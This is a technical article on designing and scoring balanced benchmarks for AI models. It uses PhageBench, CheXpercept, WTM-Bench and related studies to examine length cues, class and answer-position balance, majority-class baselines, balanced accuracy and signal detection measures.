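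Cropping doesn't force the designer to discard items, since one bacterial genome can supply many pieces. But a piece may lack the evidence needed to answer the question. It also has cut ends, which can become a cue if only one class has them.

### Weighting the scores

Weighting keeps every item and adjusts how much each one counts. In bin b, an item of class y gets the weight

$$w_{b,y} = \frac{\min(n_{b,A},\, n_{b,B})}{n_{b,y}}$$

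where n_b,A and n_b,B are the numbers of items of each class in the bin. The weighted accuracy is the total weight of the correctly answered items divided by the total weight of all items. In the four-bin example, each of the 400 short class A items has a weight of 1/4 and each of the 100 short class B items has a weight of 1. Both classes therefore count as 100 items in that bin, and the length rule again scores 50%.

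The advantage is precision. A standard approximation for the number of equally weighted items that would give the same precision is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

This comes to about 1,571 in the example, compared with the 1,200 items left after discarding. In simulations by Maruo and colleagues, adding 10% more data also generally changed weighted estimates less than matched ones, except in small samples.

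However, weighting corrects only the score. The items still contain the length cue, which affects results again whenever someone reports unweighted accuracy or uses some of the items as worked examples in a prompt. Matched items are therefore safer for a benchmark that other people will download.

### PhageBench's length controls

Hou and colleagues limit every sequence to between 500 and 50,000 bases and report additional controls that differ by task. The last column of the table is an inference from how they built the items, not one of their findings.

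| Task | Reported length control | Cue that may remain (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Phage identification | Bacterial, archaeal and fungal DNA cropped to phage lengths | Plasmids, protozoa and other viruses may differ from phages in length, and cropped pieces lack natural ends |
| Contamination detection | None | Added host DNA makes sequences longer |
| Completeness estimation | Equal classes in every length bin | Less complete fragments come from larger phages |
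| Lifestyle classification | None | Virulent and temperate phages may differ in genome length |
| Host prediction | None | Phages of different bacteria may differ in genome length |

Length comes up in the models' reasoning. While classifying the lifestyle of one phage, Gemini 3 Flash wrote, "Given its length, it's quite possibly a temperate phage". This shows that a model can associate length with lifestyle even in a test without solved examples. It doesn't show that length decides the model's answers, because Gemini 3 Flash later answered "virulent", which was wrong.

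### Phage identification

The negative class in phage identification consists of six groups of 100 sequences each. Hou and colleagues cropped the bacterial, archaeal and fungal sequences to match the phages in length. They used whole sequences for plasmids, protozoa and other viruses because their natural lengths "generally fall within our target distribution". But a group can fall within the range of phage lengths and still consist mostly of sequences shorter or longer than a typical phage sequence.

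Because half of the negatives are matched to the phages in length, a rule based on length alone could score at most 75%. It would reach that score if none of the 300 uncropped negatives shared a length with any phage. The rule could then label those 300 correctly and call everything else a phage, which would get the 600 phages right and the 300 matched negatives wrong. The real figure is probably well below 75%, because the lengths must overlap to some extent, but even a baseline of 60% would make the best model's 70.83% less impressive.

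Hou and colleagues also write that they kept a 1:1 ratio of phage to other sequences to stop models from telling the classes apart by length alone. An equal ratio doesn't prevent this, as the four-bin example shows.

Cropping may have added another cue. All the phage sequences are complete genomes, whereas half of the negatives are pieces cut at random. Many complete phage genomes in databases begin and end with the same stretch of bases, which a random piece of a bacterial genome would rarely do. A system could identify some of the phages by comparing the two ends, without recognising any phage genes. It would also mistake some plasmids and other viruses for phages, since those sequences are complete too.

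Cropping the phages in the same way would remove this difference and make the task more realistic, because biologists who screen environmental samples rarely see a whole phage. *CheckV assesses the quality and completeness of metagenome-assembled viral genomes* (Nayfach, Camargo and colleagues, 2020) reports results for 735,106 viral sequences, most of them from such samples. Only 1.9% were complete genomes, and 87.3% received the lowest grade, which generally means that at least half of the genome is missing.

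### Contamination detection

To make a contaminated item, Hou and colleagues take a complete phage genome and add a piece of DNA from a bacterium it infects, at the start, at the end or somewhere inside. If the phage has L bases and host DNA is to make up a share r of the result, the total length is

$$T = \frac{L}{1-r}$$

The table applies this to a 20,000-base phage and gives the longest phage that would fit under the 50,000-base limit after the addition.

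| Share of host DNA | Host bases added | Total length | Total relative to phage | Longest phage that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 2,857 | 22,857 | 1.14 times | 43,750 |
| 25% | 6,667 | 26,667 | 1.33 times | 37,500 |
| 50% | 20,000 | 40,000 | 2 times | 25,000 |

Hou and colleagues don't report matching the clean items for length, so contaminated sequences may tend to be longer. The 50,000-base limit could reduce this difference, but only by making the two classes contain different kinds of phage. A 40,000-base phage fits within the limit when clean or with 12.5% host DNA, but not with 25%, so the designers may have chosen smaller phages for the heavily contaminated items.

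Anyone with the released data could find the size of the length cue: measure the lengths of the 1,200 sequences and calculate a length-only baseline on held-out items. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 58.83%. If the baseline is close to 50%, length can't account for that score. If it is close to 59%, Gemini 3 Flash did no better than the baseline, though it may not have used length itself.

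The check should count the letters in the sequences rather than rely on the lengths listed beside them. One item with 50% host DNA is listed at 6,875 bases, but the formula doubles the phage length in such items, so the total should be even. Either the listed figure refers to something else or the data don't follow the published procedure exactly.

Hou and colleagues found that models detect contamination more often as the share of host DNA rises from 12.5% to 50%. More host DNA should make the task easier, but under the formula it also makes the sequence longer relative to the original phage, so the result could reflect both the added host DNA and the added length.

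Earlier tests of quality-control software varied length and contamination independently. Nayfach and colleagues built sequences of several fixed lengths, from 5,000 bases upwards, and at each length made host DNA 10%, 20% or 50% of the total. They also made purely viral sequences of the same lengths for comparison. *ViralQC* (Peng, Shang and colleagues, 2025) likewise combined fixed lengths with fixed shares of host DNA. Hou and colleagues cite this work as the precedent for their contaminated items but did not adopt its fixed lengths.

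With a fixed total of 20,000 bases, an item with 25% contamination would have 15,000 bases of phage DNA and 5,000 of host DNA, and a clean item would have 20,000 bases of phage DNA. The designer would need to crop the phage DNA from longer genomes in both cases, because otherwise only the clean items would contain complete genomes. The contaminated items would still contain a join between phage and host DNA. If each clean item joined two separate stretches of the same phage, the presence of a join alone would not distinguish the two classes.

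### Completeness estimation

Completeness estimation has the strictest length control in PhageBench. Within each length bin, Hou and colleagues used equal numbers of complete, high-quality, medium-quality and low-quality sequences, so a rule that uses only the bin scores 25%. Without this balancing, length would have been a strong cue to the completeness grade. Nayfach and colleagues found that the two were closely related in their viral sequences, with complete genomes centred on 44,000 bases.

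However, matching the lengths forces the classes to differ in another way. For most fragments, CheckV estimates completeness as

$$C = 100 \times \frac{L}{G}$$

where L is the length of the sequence and G is the expected length of the whole genome, which the program infers from related viruses. If L is the same for every class, G has to be larger wherever C is smaller. For sequences of 20,000 bases, it works out as follows.

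| Grade | CheckV's range | Example | Implied size of whole genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Closed genome | 100% | 20,000 bases |
| High quality | Over 90% | 95% | 21,053 bases |
| Medium quality | 50–90% | 70% | 28,571 bases |
| Low quality | Under 50% | 25% | 80,000 bases |

The low-quality items in a bin therefore come from much larger phages than the complete ones. Genome size is a strong clue to the kind of virus, since Peng and colleagues found that genomes within a genus differ in length by only about 6% on average. No choice of items can remove this difference, because completeness is the ratio of an item's length to its full genome's length, and classes that matched in both would have the same completeness.

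This difference may create a shortcut. CheckV estimates how much of a genome is present by comparing the sequence's length with that of related genomes. A model could instead answer "low quality" whenever a sequence looks like part of a large phage. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these approaches. One possible test is to show the model fragments of different lengths from the same large phage. A model that judges completeness should change its answer as the fragments get longer, while one that only recognises large phages would keep answering "low quality".

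### Length in bases and length in tokens

A tokenizer splits DNA into tokens before a language model processes it. The models in PhageBench use byte pair encoding, which gives frequent strings of letters their own tokens, so a sequence that contains many of these strings needs fewer tokens. For example, 20,000 bases become 8,000 tokens at an average of 2.5 bases per token, but 10,000 tokens at an average of 2. Two classes with the same length in bases can therefore differ in token count if their composition differs.

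Hou and colleagues used each model's default tokenizer and reported lengths in bases. Matching sequences by token count would not work across all models, because models from different companies split the same sequence differently. A designer can instead repeat the length-only baseline with token counts from each tokenizer. Hou and colleagues suggest that future work could insert spaces between bases so that each base becomes a separate token. They propose this to keep biologically meaningful patterns intact, but it would also make token counts correspond to base counts.

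Inputs padded to the same size can also reveal their original length. DeepTFactor represents every protein as a table with room for 1,000 amino acids and fills the unused places with zeros. Amato and colleagues point out that the number of zeros depends on the protein's length, so a classifier could learn from the padding.

### Reporting accuracy by length

Length matching removes a cue, but the average score still depends on which lengths are in the test. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) show this in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, though for the length of the solution rather than the input. They trained small models to turn one grid of digits into another through a series of moves. Their test, TranSGrid, had equal numbers of puzzles built with each number of moves from 1 to 12. The largest model solved 55.3% overall, but it solved 95.9% of puzzles with up to four moves, 54.3%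 of those with five to eight, and 15.8% of the longer ones. With a different mix of lengths, the same model could have scored almost anywhere between 15.8% and 95.9%.

Qi and colleagues also compared TranSGrid with an ordinary test set that has the same range of lengths. The same model solved 79.6% of the ordinary set. The gap remained when they compared puzzles of equal length, so longer solutions can't be the reason that TranSGrid is harder.

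Hou and colleagues report accuracy by length bin for all of PhageBench's tasks except host prediction, which had too few suitable items. The best models identify phages about equally well at every length. They detect contamination better in longer sequences, but get worse at estimating completeness as sequences approach 50,000 bases. Lifestyle classification stays close to chance throughout.

The decline in completeness estimation is the easiest of these results to interpret because each bin contains the four classes in equal numbers, so a changing mix of classes can't explain it. The cause of the improvement in contamination detection is less clear. Hou and colleagues plausibly attribute it to the additional evidence in longer sequences, but if contaminated items are more common among those sequences, a model that tends to answer "contaminated" would also score higher there. Scores for individual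 bins are also imprecise. If the task's 1,200 items were spread evenly over ten bins, each would have 120, and the margin of error would be about nine percentage points.

Long and short sequences in PhageBench also come from different phages, so the bins differ in more than length. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) avoid a similar problem in *100-LongBench* by building each item to a target length. Their benchmark tests how well language models handle long texts, using eight tasks such as answering questions and summarising. For a typical item, they choose an article that contains the answer, add unrelated articles of a similar kind until the total is just below the target, such as 128,000 tokens, and then shuffle the articles. Each task has 100 items at each of five lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, so no single length dominates the average.

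In older benchmarks, texts of similar length often dominate the average score. Yang and colleagues used LongBench to examine several methods for extending the length of text a model can handle. On one LongBench summarisation task, most texts have fewer than 4,000 tokens, and each method's average score was close to its score on those short texts. *LongBench* (2023) had also introduced a second version, LongBench-E, with a more even spread of lengths.

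An average over equally common lengths still mixes two abilities, because a model that is good at the task will score well on long texts even if length hurts it badly. Yang and colleagues therefore measure the change relative to the model's performance on short texts:

$$LC_l = \frac{S_l - \text{Base}}{\text{Base}}$$

In this measure, called LongScore, S_l is the score at length l, and Base is the average score at 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens. The paper reports these results for four small open models from 2024.

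| Model | Base score | Average score, 8,000 to 128,000 tokens | Average LongScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.1 | 40.7 | −31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.4 | 39.8 | −30.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 44.0 | 36.3 | −17.4% |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 28.7 | 20.4 | −28.8% |

The models rank in the same order by average score as by base score. Under LongScore, Llama 3.1-8B moves from third to first because it loses the smallest share of its short-text performance. Someone choosing a model to read long documents would still want Qwen2.5-14B, which has the higher average, but a developer comparing ways to extend a model's context length would learn more from LongScore.

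Yang and colleagues warn that LongScore fluctuates when the base score is low. The score would also need adjusting for a multiple-choice benchmark like PhageBench, where guessing earns points. If accuracy on a yes-or-no task falls from 60% to 50%, LongScore is −17%, although the model now does no better than guessing. If the accuracies are first converted to kappa, the fall is from 0.2 to 0 and LongScore is −100%.

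DNA can't be padded with unrelated material in this way, but designers can cut pieces of several lengths from the same genome. Nayfach and colleagues did something similar when they calibrated CheckV. They cut random fragments of set lengths, from 200 to 50,000 bases, from their reference genomes and measured how the error in estimated genome length changed with fragment length. A version of PhageBench built this way would include the same phages in every length bin. It would suit phage identification better than lifestyle classification, because a short piece of a temperate phage may lack the genes that reveal its lifestyle.

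## Balancing classes, subclasses and answer positions

Even when every class has the same distribution of input lengths, one answer may be right more often than the others. Balancing the classes prevents this, but only within the set of items the designer balanced. Designers therefore have to check the balance again within each kind of item, across the answer letters, and whenever they pool results.

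### The majority-class baseline

The majority-class baseline is the accuracy of a system that gives the most common answer to every item:

$$M = \max_y \frac{n_y}{N}$$

N is the number of items, and n_y is the number whose correct answer is y. When k answers are equally common, M equals 1/k, the chance level.

Without balanced classes, guessing can score highly on completeness estimation. Since 87.3% of the viral sequences that Nayfach and colleagues graded received the lowest grade, a system that always answered "low quality" would score about 87% on a random sample of them. Guessing each grade in proportion to its frequency would score about 77%. With PhageBench's four equal classes, both strategies would score 25%.

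*The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (Gorla and Puduppully, 2026) compared Tabula-8B, a language model that predicts one column of a table from the others, with this baseline. The model was 94.9% accurate at predicting strokes, the same as always giving the most common answer. On a set of Uber trips, it scored 84.5%, against a baseline of 93.2%. It failed to beat the baseline on 65 of 165 datasets. Gorla and Puduppully also surveyed five earlier papers on such models, and none reported this comparison.

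Subtracting the baseline from the accuracy can also hide skill. On a dataset of space missions, Tabula-8B scored 90.4% against a baseline of 90.3%, but its kappa was 0.242. The model correctly classified some missions with rarer outcomes but misclassified about as many with the common outcome.

A designer who doesn't want to discard items can report balanced accuracy, which counts each class equally. *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (2026) uses it for a test in which models judge whether a step of reasoning is correct. Most of the steps are correct, but a model that always gives the same answer still scores only 50%. The mix of labels among the solved examples in a prompt also matters, because language models tend to favour the most common label. In this test, 66% to 95% of the solved examples were correct steps.

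### Balance within each kind of item

A test can include equal numbers of every kind of question and still have predictable answers. *Typological Feature Prediction with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of 1,200 items on whether a language has a given feature. The items are split equally between well-documented and poorly documented languages, and among four types of feature, but some features are present in most languages and others in few. The majority baseline reaches a balanced accuracy of 75.1%. Giving the same answer to every item would score 50%, so the baseline evidently uses the most common value of each feature. A system could match it by knowing only how common each feature is, and nothing about the particular language.

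Designers can adapt the length-only baseline to this case by replacing the length ranges with any groups that a system might recognise, such as items from the same source. The rule then gives the most common answer in each group.

Hou and colleagues balance PhageBench at several levels.

| What they balance | How | Shortcut it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Phage and other DNA | 600 sequences each | Always giving the same answer |
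| Kinds of other DNA | 100 sequences from each of six sources, about 8.3% of the set each | Recognising one dominant source, such as bacteria, and calling everything else a phage |
| Completeness grades | 250 sequences each, with equal numbers in every length bin | Always giving the most common grade |
| Taxonomic levels in host prediction | 400 questions each on order, family and genus | Scoring well by being good at the most common level |
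| Hosts within each level | Even numbers of each host | Choosing the host that most phages in the database infect |
| Wrong options in host prediction | Drawn from the same level as the right answer | Eliminating options that don't fit the question |
| Answer letters | Nearly equal numbers of correct answers at each letter | Always choosing the same letter |

The mix of non-phage sources can change the score a great deal, even when the classes are balanced 1:1. Gemini 3 Flash was right on 99.0% of the phages, 69.0% of the protozoa and 10.0% of the plasmids. With balanced classes, its accuracy would have been 84.0% if all the non-phage sequences had been protozoa and 54.5% if they had all been plasmids. Equal shares keep any one source from dominating the result, but they are a convention and don't estimate what a biologist's sample contains.

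Suppose the family questions for host prediction cover ten families, and one family is the right answer 40% of the time. If the designer draws three wrong options at random from the other nine families, the common family also appears as a wrong option in a third of the remaining questions. A model that picks it whenever it appears, and guesses otherwise, scores 50%, twice the chance level. If all ten families are correct equally often, each is right in a quarter of the questions where it appears, so the same strategy scores 25%.

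This calculation assumes that every other family is equally likely to become a wrong option. Hou and colleagues say they chose the wrong options at random from hosts at the same level, but they don't say whether common hosts were more likely to be chosen. If they were, a common host would appear more often as a wrong option than as the right one, and a model could score higher by avoiding it.

Drawing options from the same taxonomic level matters because a name's ending can reveal its level. Bacterial family names end in "-aceae" and order names end in "-ales", so a model asked for a family could rule out an order by its spelling. However, two hosts at the same level may be only distantly related. One PhageBench question offers both Enterobacteriaceae and Staphylococcaceae, which are easier to tell apart than two families from the same order. A designer who wants to test finer distinctions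 could draw the wrong options from close relatives of the correct host.

### Balancing the answer letters

Correct answers tend to be unevenly spread across the letters if nobody shuffles the options. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found this in multiple-choice questions written by language models. LLaMA models often put the correct answer at A, Gemini models favoured B and C, and nearly all models underused D.

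Shuffling the options only approximately balances the positions of the correct answers. With 1,200 four-option questions, random shuffling usually puts between 22.5% and 27.5% of the correct answers at any given letter. With 100 questions, the range is about 16.5% to 33.5%, so an exact quota for each letter works better for a small test. *EgoTools* (2026), which presents a first-person video benchmark, derives the random order from each question's identifier so that anyone can reproduce it, and also checks the finished set for uneven answer positions.

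A common measure of evenness is normalised entropy, which *Video-Index* (2026) uses in an audit of video benchmarks:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \ln p_i$$

Here p_i is the share of correct answers at position i, and H is 1 when all k positions are equally common. H can make an answer key look more even than it is. In the CheXpercept question about the corrected outline, the four positions hold 24%, 29%, 26% and 21% of the correct answers. H is about 0.995, but always choosing the second option scores 29%. *Video-Index* therefore also reports the accuracy of always choosing the most common position, which is the majority-class baseline applied to answer letters.

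If a question has several parts, the designer has to balance whole answer patterns. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) studies Vietnamese school exams in which some questions have four statements to mark true or false. In a balanced key, each of the sixteen possible patterns would occur 6.25% of the time, but the most common one occurs 14.5% of the time.

### A model's preference for a letter

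Balancing the correct answers across positions doesn't change how a model chooses between them. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a question-answering system that chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times on 50 questions, although the correct answers were probably spread almost evenly. This skew wasn't visible in the system's overall accuracy of 84%.

Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers and chooses D whenever it is unsure. It scores 100% if the correct answers are all at D and 60% if they are all at A. With a balanced key it scores 70%, the same as a model that guesses at random when unsure. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gives the general reason: a blind guesser's probabilities for the four letters add up to 1, so its average score over the four possible positions of the correct answer is always 25%.

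Researchers can measure the preference itself by moving the correct answer. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the correct answer at A for every question in MMLU, a general-knowledge test, then at B, C and D. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each model's scores at its best and worst positions. The last column comes from a smaller set of questions in Chinese.

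| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer with five solved examples | Step-by-step answer | Step-by-step answer in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

Larger models and step-by-step answers generally reduced the effect, but GPT-5.2's result in Chinese shows that a large model can still be affected. Li and colleagues also found that DeepSeek models performed almost equally well at every answer position when they reasoned at length before answering.

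The models tested on PhageBench answered step by step in English, which should limit the effect of any preference for an answer position. But many of them were close to guessing, and such a preference has more influence when a model rates the options about equally. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found this in economic choices, where position mattered most when the two options were nearly equal in value.

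Asking each question with its options in several orders and taking a majority vote can correct some errors caused by answer position. In *PageRecall*, this raised accuracy on a development set from 85.4% to 90.2%, but the gain came from only two questions. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) suggests that correcting for letter preference alone has limited value. After the correction, reordering the options changed the models' answers almost as often as before, although the changes were less skewed towards particular letters.

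Shuffling the options also helps to show whether a model is biased toward a particular answer or a particular position. In PhageBench, a model that always answers "phage" gets every phage right and everything else wrong, whereas one that always answers "A" gets about half of each class right. CheXpercept's yes-or-no questions always list "Yes" first, so a bias toward "Yes" looks the same as a bias toward the first option.

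### How pooling unbalances CheXpercept

CheXpercept has 700 cases on each of its three paths, and the X-rays on two of those paths show the lesion. Stage 1 asks whether the lesion is visible. When Choi and colleagues pool the paths at this stage, "yes" is correct in 1,400 cases and "no" in 700, so the majority-class baseline is 66.7%. The table of correct answers in their appendix shows this 2:1 ratio, although the appendix also describes stage 1 as balanced by construction.

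Balanced accuracy, calculated here from the results for each path, changes how some models compare. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Correct when lesion is present | Correct when lesion is absent | Published accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 95.9 | 84.7 | 92.2 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 90.9 | 92.3 | 91.3 | 91.6 |
| MedGemma1.5-4B | 100.0 | 0.4 | 66.8 | 50.2 |
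| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 62.7 | 73.6 | 66.3 | 68.1 |

MedGemma1.5-4B classified all but three of the 2,100 X-rays as having a lesion, yet its published accuracy is slightly higher than HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B's. Its depth on lesion-free cases, the average number of stages passed, rounds to 0.00. HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B detects lesions poorly but can distinguish the two classes to some extent. At the top of the ranking, Qwen3.5-122B overtakes Qwen3.6-27B.

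Stage 2 asks whether an outline needs revision, and the correct answer is "yes" in 700 cases and "no" in 700. GLM-4.6V always answered "no" and so scored 50.0% in oracle-passed scoring. End-to-end scoring still favours a model that always reports a lesion. Every X-ray at stage 2 has a lesion, so such a model loses none of these cases at stage 1, whereas a more careful model loses any in which it misses the lesion. MedGemma1.5-4B's end-to-end score of 49.3% at stage 2 is the third highest of the 14 models.

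Choi and colleagues could restore the balance at stage 1 by adding 700 lesion-free X-rays or by counting each existing lesion-free X-ray twice. For end-to-end scores at stage 2, they could subtract the 50% that a model would get by always answering "yes".

### Capping a common answer

At stage 3, the model chooses the points where the outline should expand and those where it should shrink, or answers "None". Choi and colleagues kept "None" below half of the correct answers to each question so that always choosing it could not beat chance. But chance is 50% only when there are two possible answers. With four points on the image, a model can select any combination of them or none, so there are 16 possible answers and chance is about 6%.

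The table compares the most common answers at stages 3 and 4 with the models' oracle-passed accuracies.

| Question | Most common answer | Its share | Best model | Models that beat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where to expand the outline | None | 26.9% | 22.3% | 0 of 14 |
| Where to shrink the outline | None | 49.1% | 57.0% | 1 of 14 |
| How many lung zones the lesion occupies | One | 34.6% | 75.2% | 13 of 14 |
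| How much of the lung it covers | Less than a third | 48.3% | 79.8% | 8 of 14 |
| How the two lungs compare | Lesion in one lung only | 66.8% | 87.7% | 9 of 14 |

A system that always answers "None" outperformed every model at expanding the outline. The overall stage 3 score is less vulnerable to this shortcut because every faulty outline needs at least one change, so a model that answers "None" to both questions always fails the stage.

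Removing some of these imbalances would mean discarding many items. The lesion is larger in the left lung in only 2.5% of cases, because the heart covers part of that lung. That is about 30 cases, so a test with equal numbers of all four comparison answers could keep only about 120 of the current 1,200 items.

### Balancing class, length and source together

Even when each property is balanced separately, their combination can strongly predict the answer. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) uses a collection of true and false logical statements. In one part of the collection, 99.0% of the statements with short proofs are true, compared with 14.3% of those with longer proofs. A test with equal numbers of short-proof and longer-proof statements would be nearly balanced, at 56.7% true, but a rule that answered "true" for short proofs and "false" for longer ones would score about 92%.

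Joint balancing prevents this by controlling the number of items in each combination of properties, called a cell. Two classes, ten length bins and six sources make 2 × 10 × 6 = 120 cells. A test of 1,200 items would then have ten items per cell, and the margin of error for one cell could be as large as 31 percentage points. If the rarest cell had only three suitable items, keeping all cells equal would limit the whole test to 360 items.

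Cutting every group to the size of the smallest can discard most of a test set. *EMBRACE* (2026) presents a system for grading images of human embryos and tests it on 914 images, which fall into six groups by stage of development and symmetry. The largest group has 374 images and the smallest has 37, so six equal groups would leave only 222. *EMBRACE* instead uses the same group proportions in its training and test sets, which ensures that every group appears in the test but doesn't lower the majority-class baseline.

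With more properties, even listing the cells becomes impractical. *Overcoming the Generalization Limits of SLM Finetuning for Shape-Based Extraction* (2025) describes a dataset for extracting facts about people or things from text. The facts occur in 331 combinations, so the researchers controlled only the distribution of the rare ones.

Designers can keep many more items by equalising the classes within each stratum but letting the strata differ in size. In the earlier example with four length bins, this kept 1,200 items, compared with 800 when every bin had to be the same size. Either way, a rule that predicts the class from the stratum alone scores 50%. The sizes of the strata affect only the average score, and designers can account for this by weighting the strata or reporting each one separately.

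### Rebalancing the types of task

Changing the mix of tasks changes the meaning of the average score even when there is no label to guess. In *Back to the Future*, Uniyal, Singh and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, WTM-Bench, by removing objects such as formulas and charts from finished spreadsheets. An AI agent has to recreate the missing objects from a written instruction.

| Type of task | Share of the full collection | Share of WTM-Bench | Tasks in WTM-Bench |
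|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas | 67.5% | 41.3% | 62 |
| Conditional formatting | 22.7% | 20.0% | 30 |
| Charts | 8.3% | 23.3% | 35 |
| Pivot tables (summaries of data by category) | 0.8% | 15.3% | 23 |

Uniyal and colleagues rebalanced the tasks because an average over the full collection would mostly measure skill with formulas. WTM-Bench is still far from even because pivot-table tasks are scarce. They make up 0.8% of the 2,957 classified tasks in the full collection, or about 24, and WTM-Bench uses 23 of them. A benchmark with equal numbers of all four task types could therefore have had at most about 96 tasks.

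We can estimate the effect on the average from the scores for each type. These are the agents' partial-credit scores when they worked through VBA, Excel's built-in programming language.

| Model | Mix of the full collection | Mix of WTM-Bench | Four equal types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.3% | 48.9% | 42.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.8% | 40.4% | 33.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.6% | 33.9% | 29.0% |

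The scores by type don't exactly reproduce the published averages (e.g. 54.0% for Claude Opus 4.6), so the table shows only the approximate size of the change. Claude Opus 4.6 scores about eight points lower on WTM-Bench than on the full collection, mainly because it scores 65% on formulas and 10% on pivot tables. Sonnet's lead over Haiku shrinks from about ten points to under seven, since much of that lead comes from formulas.

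An average over the full collection is a better guide to how an agent would do on similar spreadsheets with the same mix of tasks. The WTM-Bench average better reflects the range of tasks an agent can handle, but 15.3% of it depends on just 23 pivot-table tasks.

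## Reading scores from a balanced test

When the classes are equal in size, accuracy is easy to interpret because both classes count equally and always giving the same answer scores no better than chance. Hou and colleagues chose accuracy as PhageBench's main metric for this reason, writing that it "provides an unbiased measure of model performance" under class balance. But accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of correct answers in each class, and systems that behave very differently can have the same average.

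### The rates behind an accuracy

In phage identification, phages are the positive items and all other sequences are the negative ones. True positives (TP) are phages that the system calls phages, and false negatives (FN) are phages that it misses. False positives (FP) are other sequences that it calls phages, and true negatives (TN) are other sequences that it correctly rejects. The true positive rate (TPR), which is the same as recall, and the false positive rate (FPR) are

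$$\text{TPR} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN}$$

Accuracy depends on both rates and on π, the share of positive items:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \pi\,\text{TPR} + (1 - \pi)(1 - \text{FPR})$$

In the same terms, balanced accuracy is

$$\text{Balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{TPR} + (1 - \text{FPR})}{2}$$

The two measures are equal when π is one half, as Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) note in *Balanced Accuracy*. They recommend balanced accuracy for unequal classes because it carries the same information as Youden's J, which is TPR minus FPR. A system that ignores its input flags both classes at the same rate, so its J is 0.

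F1 can also be written in counts:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

The F1 formula doesn't include true negatives. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives an example with 90 true positives, 10 false negatives and 10 false positives. F1 is 0.90 whether the system correctly rejects 10,000 negative items or none. On a balanced test, a system that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67, which looks better than its accuracy of 50%.

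### What Gemini 3 Flash does in phage identification

Gemini 3 Flash answered 850 of the 1,200 items correctly (70.83%). It recognised 594 of the 600 phages (99.0%), so it must have correctly rejected 256 of the 600 other sequences (42.7%).

| | Called a phage | Called something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phages | 594 | 6 | 600 |
| Other DNA | 344 | 256 | 600 |

Its true positive rate is therefore 99.0% and its false positive rate is 57.3%. It called 78.2% of all items phages (its flag rate), although only half of them are. The same answers give an F1 of 0.77 with phages as the positive class and 0.59 with other DNA as the positive class.

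These figures show that Gemini 3 Flash could distinguish phages from other DNA to some extent, but also tended to answer "phage". A model with only that tendency would flag phages and other DNA equally often, but Gemini 3 Flash flagged phages far more often. A fixed preference for one answer also can't explain why it flagged 31% of protozoa but 90% of plasmids. Its errors still show the tendency, because it flagged other DNA as phage 344 times and missed six phages.

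Signal detection theory, a framework from the study of perception, separates the two. It assumes that each item gives the system some amount of evidence, and that the system answers "yes" when the evidence passes a threshold, the criterion. Sensitivity (d′) measures how well the evidence separates the classes, and c measures where the criterion lies:

$$d' = z(\text{TPR}) - z(\text{FPR}) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{TPR}) + z(\text{FPR})\right]$$

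The function z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve below which that proportion of the area lies. A negative c means the model leans towards answering "yes". For Gemini 3 Flash, d′ is about 2.1 and c is about −1.3. With the same d′ and a neutral criterion (c = 0), it would have scored about 86%.

That 86% is only a rough estimate, because the formulas assume that the evidence for both classes follows bell curves of equal width. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found unequal widths in every model it tested, and six kinds of non-phage DNA are unlikely to form a single bell curve. A better test would have the model estimate the probability that each sequence is a phage. Researchers could then calculate AUROC, or choose a stricter cut-off on some items and measure accuracy on the rest.

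The prompt's wording may contribute to the leaning. Hou and colleagues begin it by telling the model that it is an expert in phage genomics, which could make "phage" seem the expected answer. Running the same items with a neutral introduction would test this.

### What the plasmid errors mean

Hou and colleagues point out that phages and plasmids are both mobile genetic elements found in bacteria and have similar composition. They infer that the models rely on broad statistical features and fail to find the genes that define a phage, such as those for its shell and tail. The results fit this explanation, but they would also fit a model that mostly distinguishes bacteria-like DNA from the DNA of more complex organisms, which would be a shortcut in a phage test. Cut ends can't explain the gap between protozoa and plasmids, because the designers used whole sequences for both.

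Plasmids are difficult for specialised software too. *Expanding standards in viromics* tested virus-finding programs on plasmid sequences alone, and one program wrongly flagged more than 40% of them as viral in some conditions. It also warns that plasmid databases contain some phage genomes, so a few of the apparent errors in such tests may be correct. But mislabelled sequences would have to be very common to account for a false positive rate of 90%.

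### One-sided answers

Some researchers report the lower of the two class accuracies because an average can hide a bias towards one answer. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, call this the competence floor. They asked 29 models 14,320 yes-or-no questions about what follows from sentences with words such as "probably" and "might". Most models favoured "yes" or "no" regardless of the logic, and only nine had a competence floor above chance.

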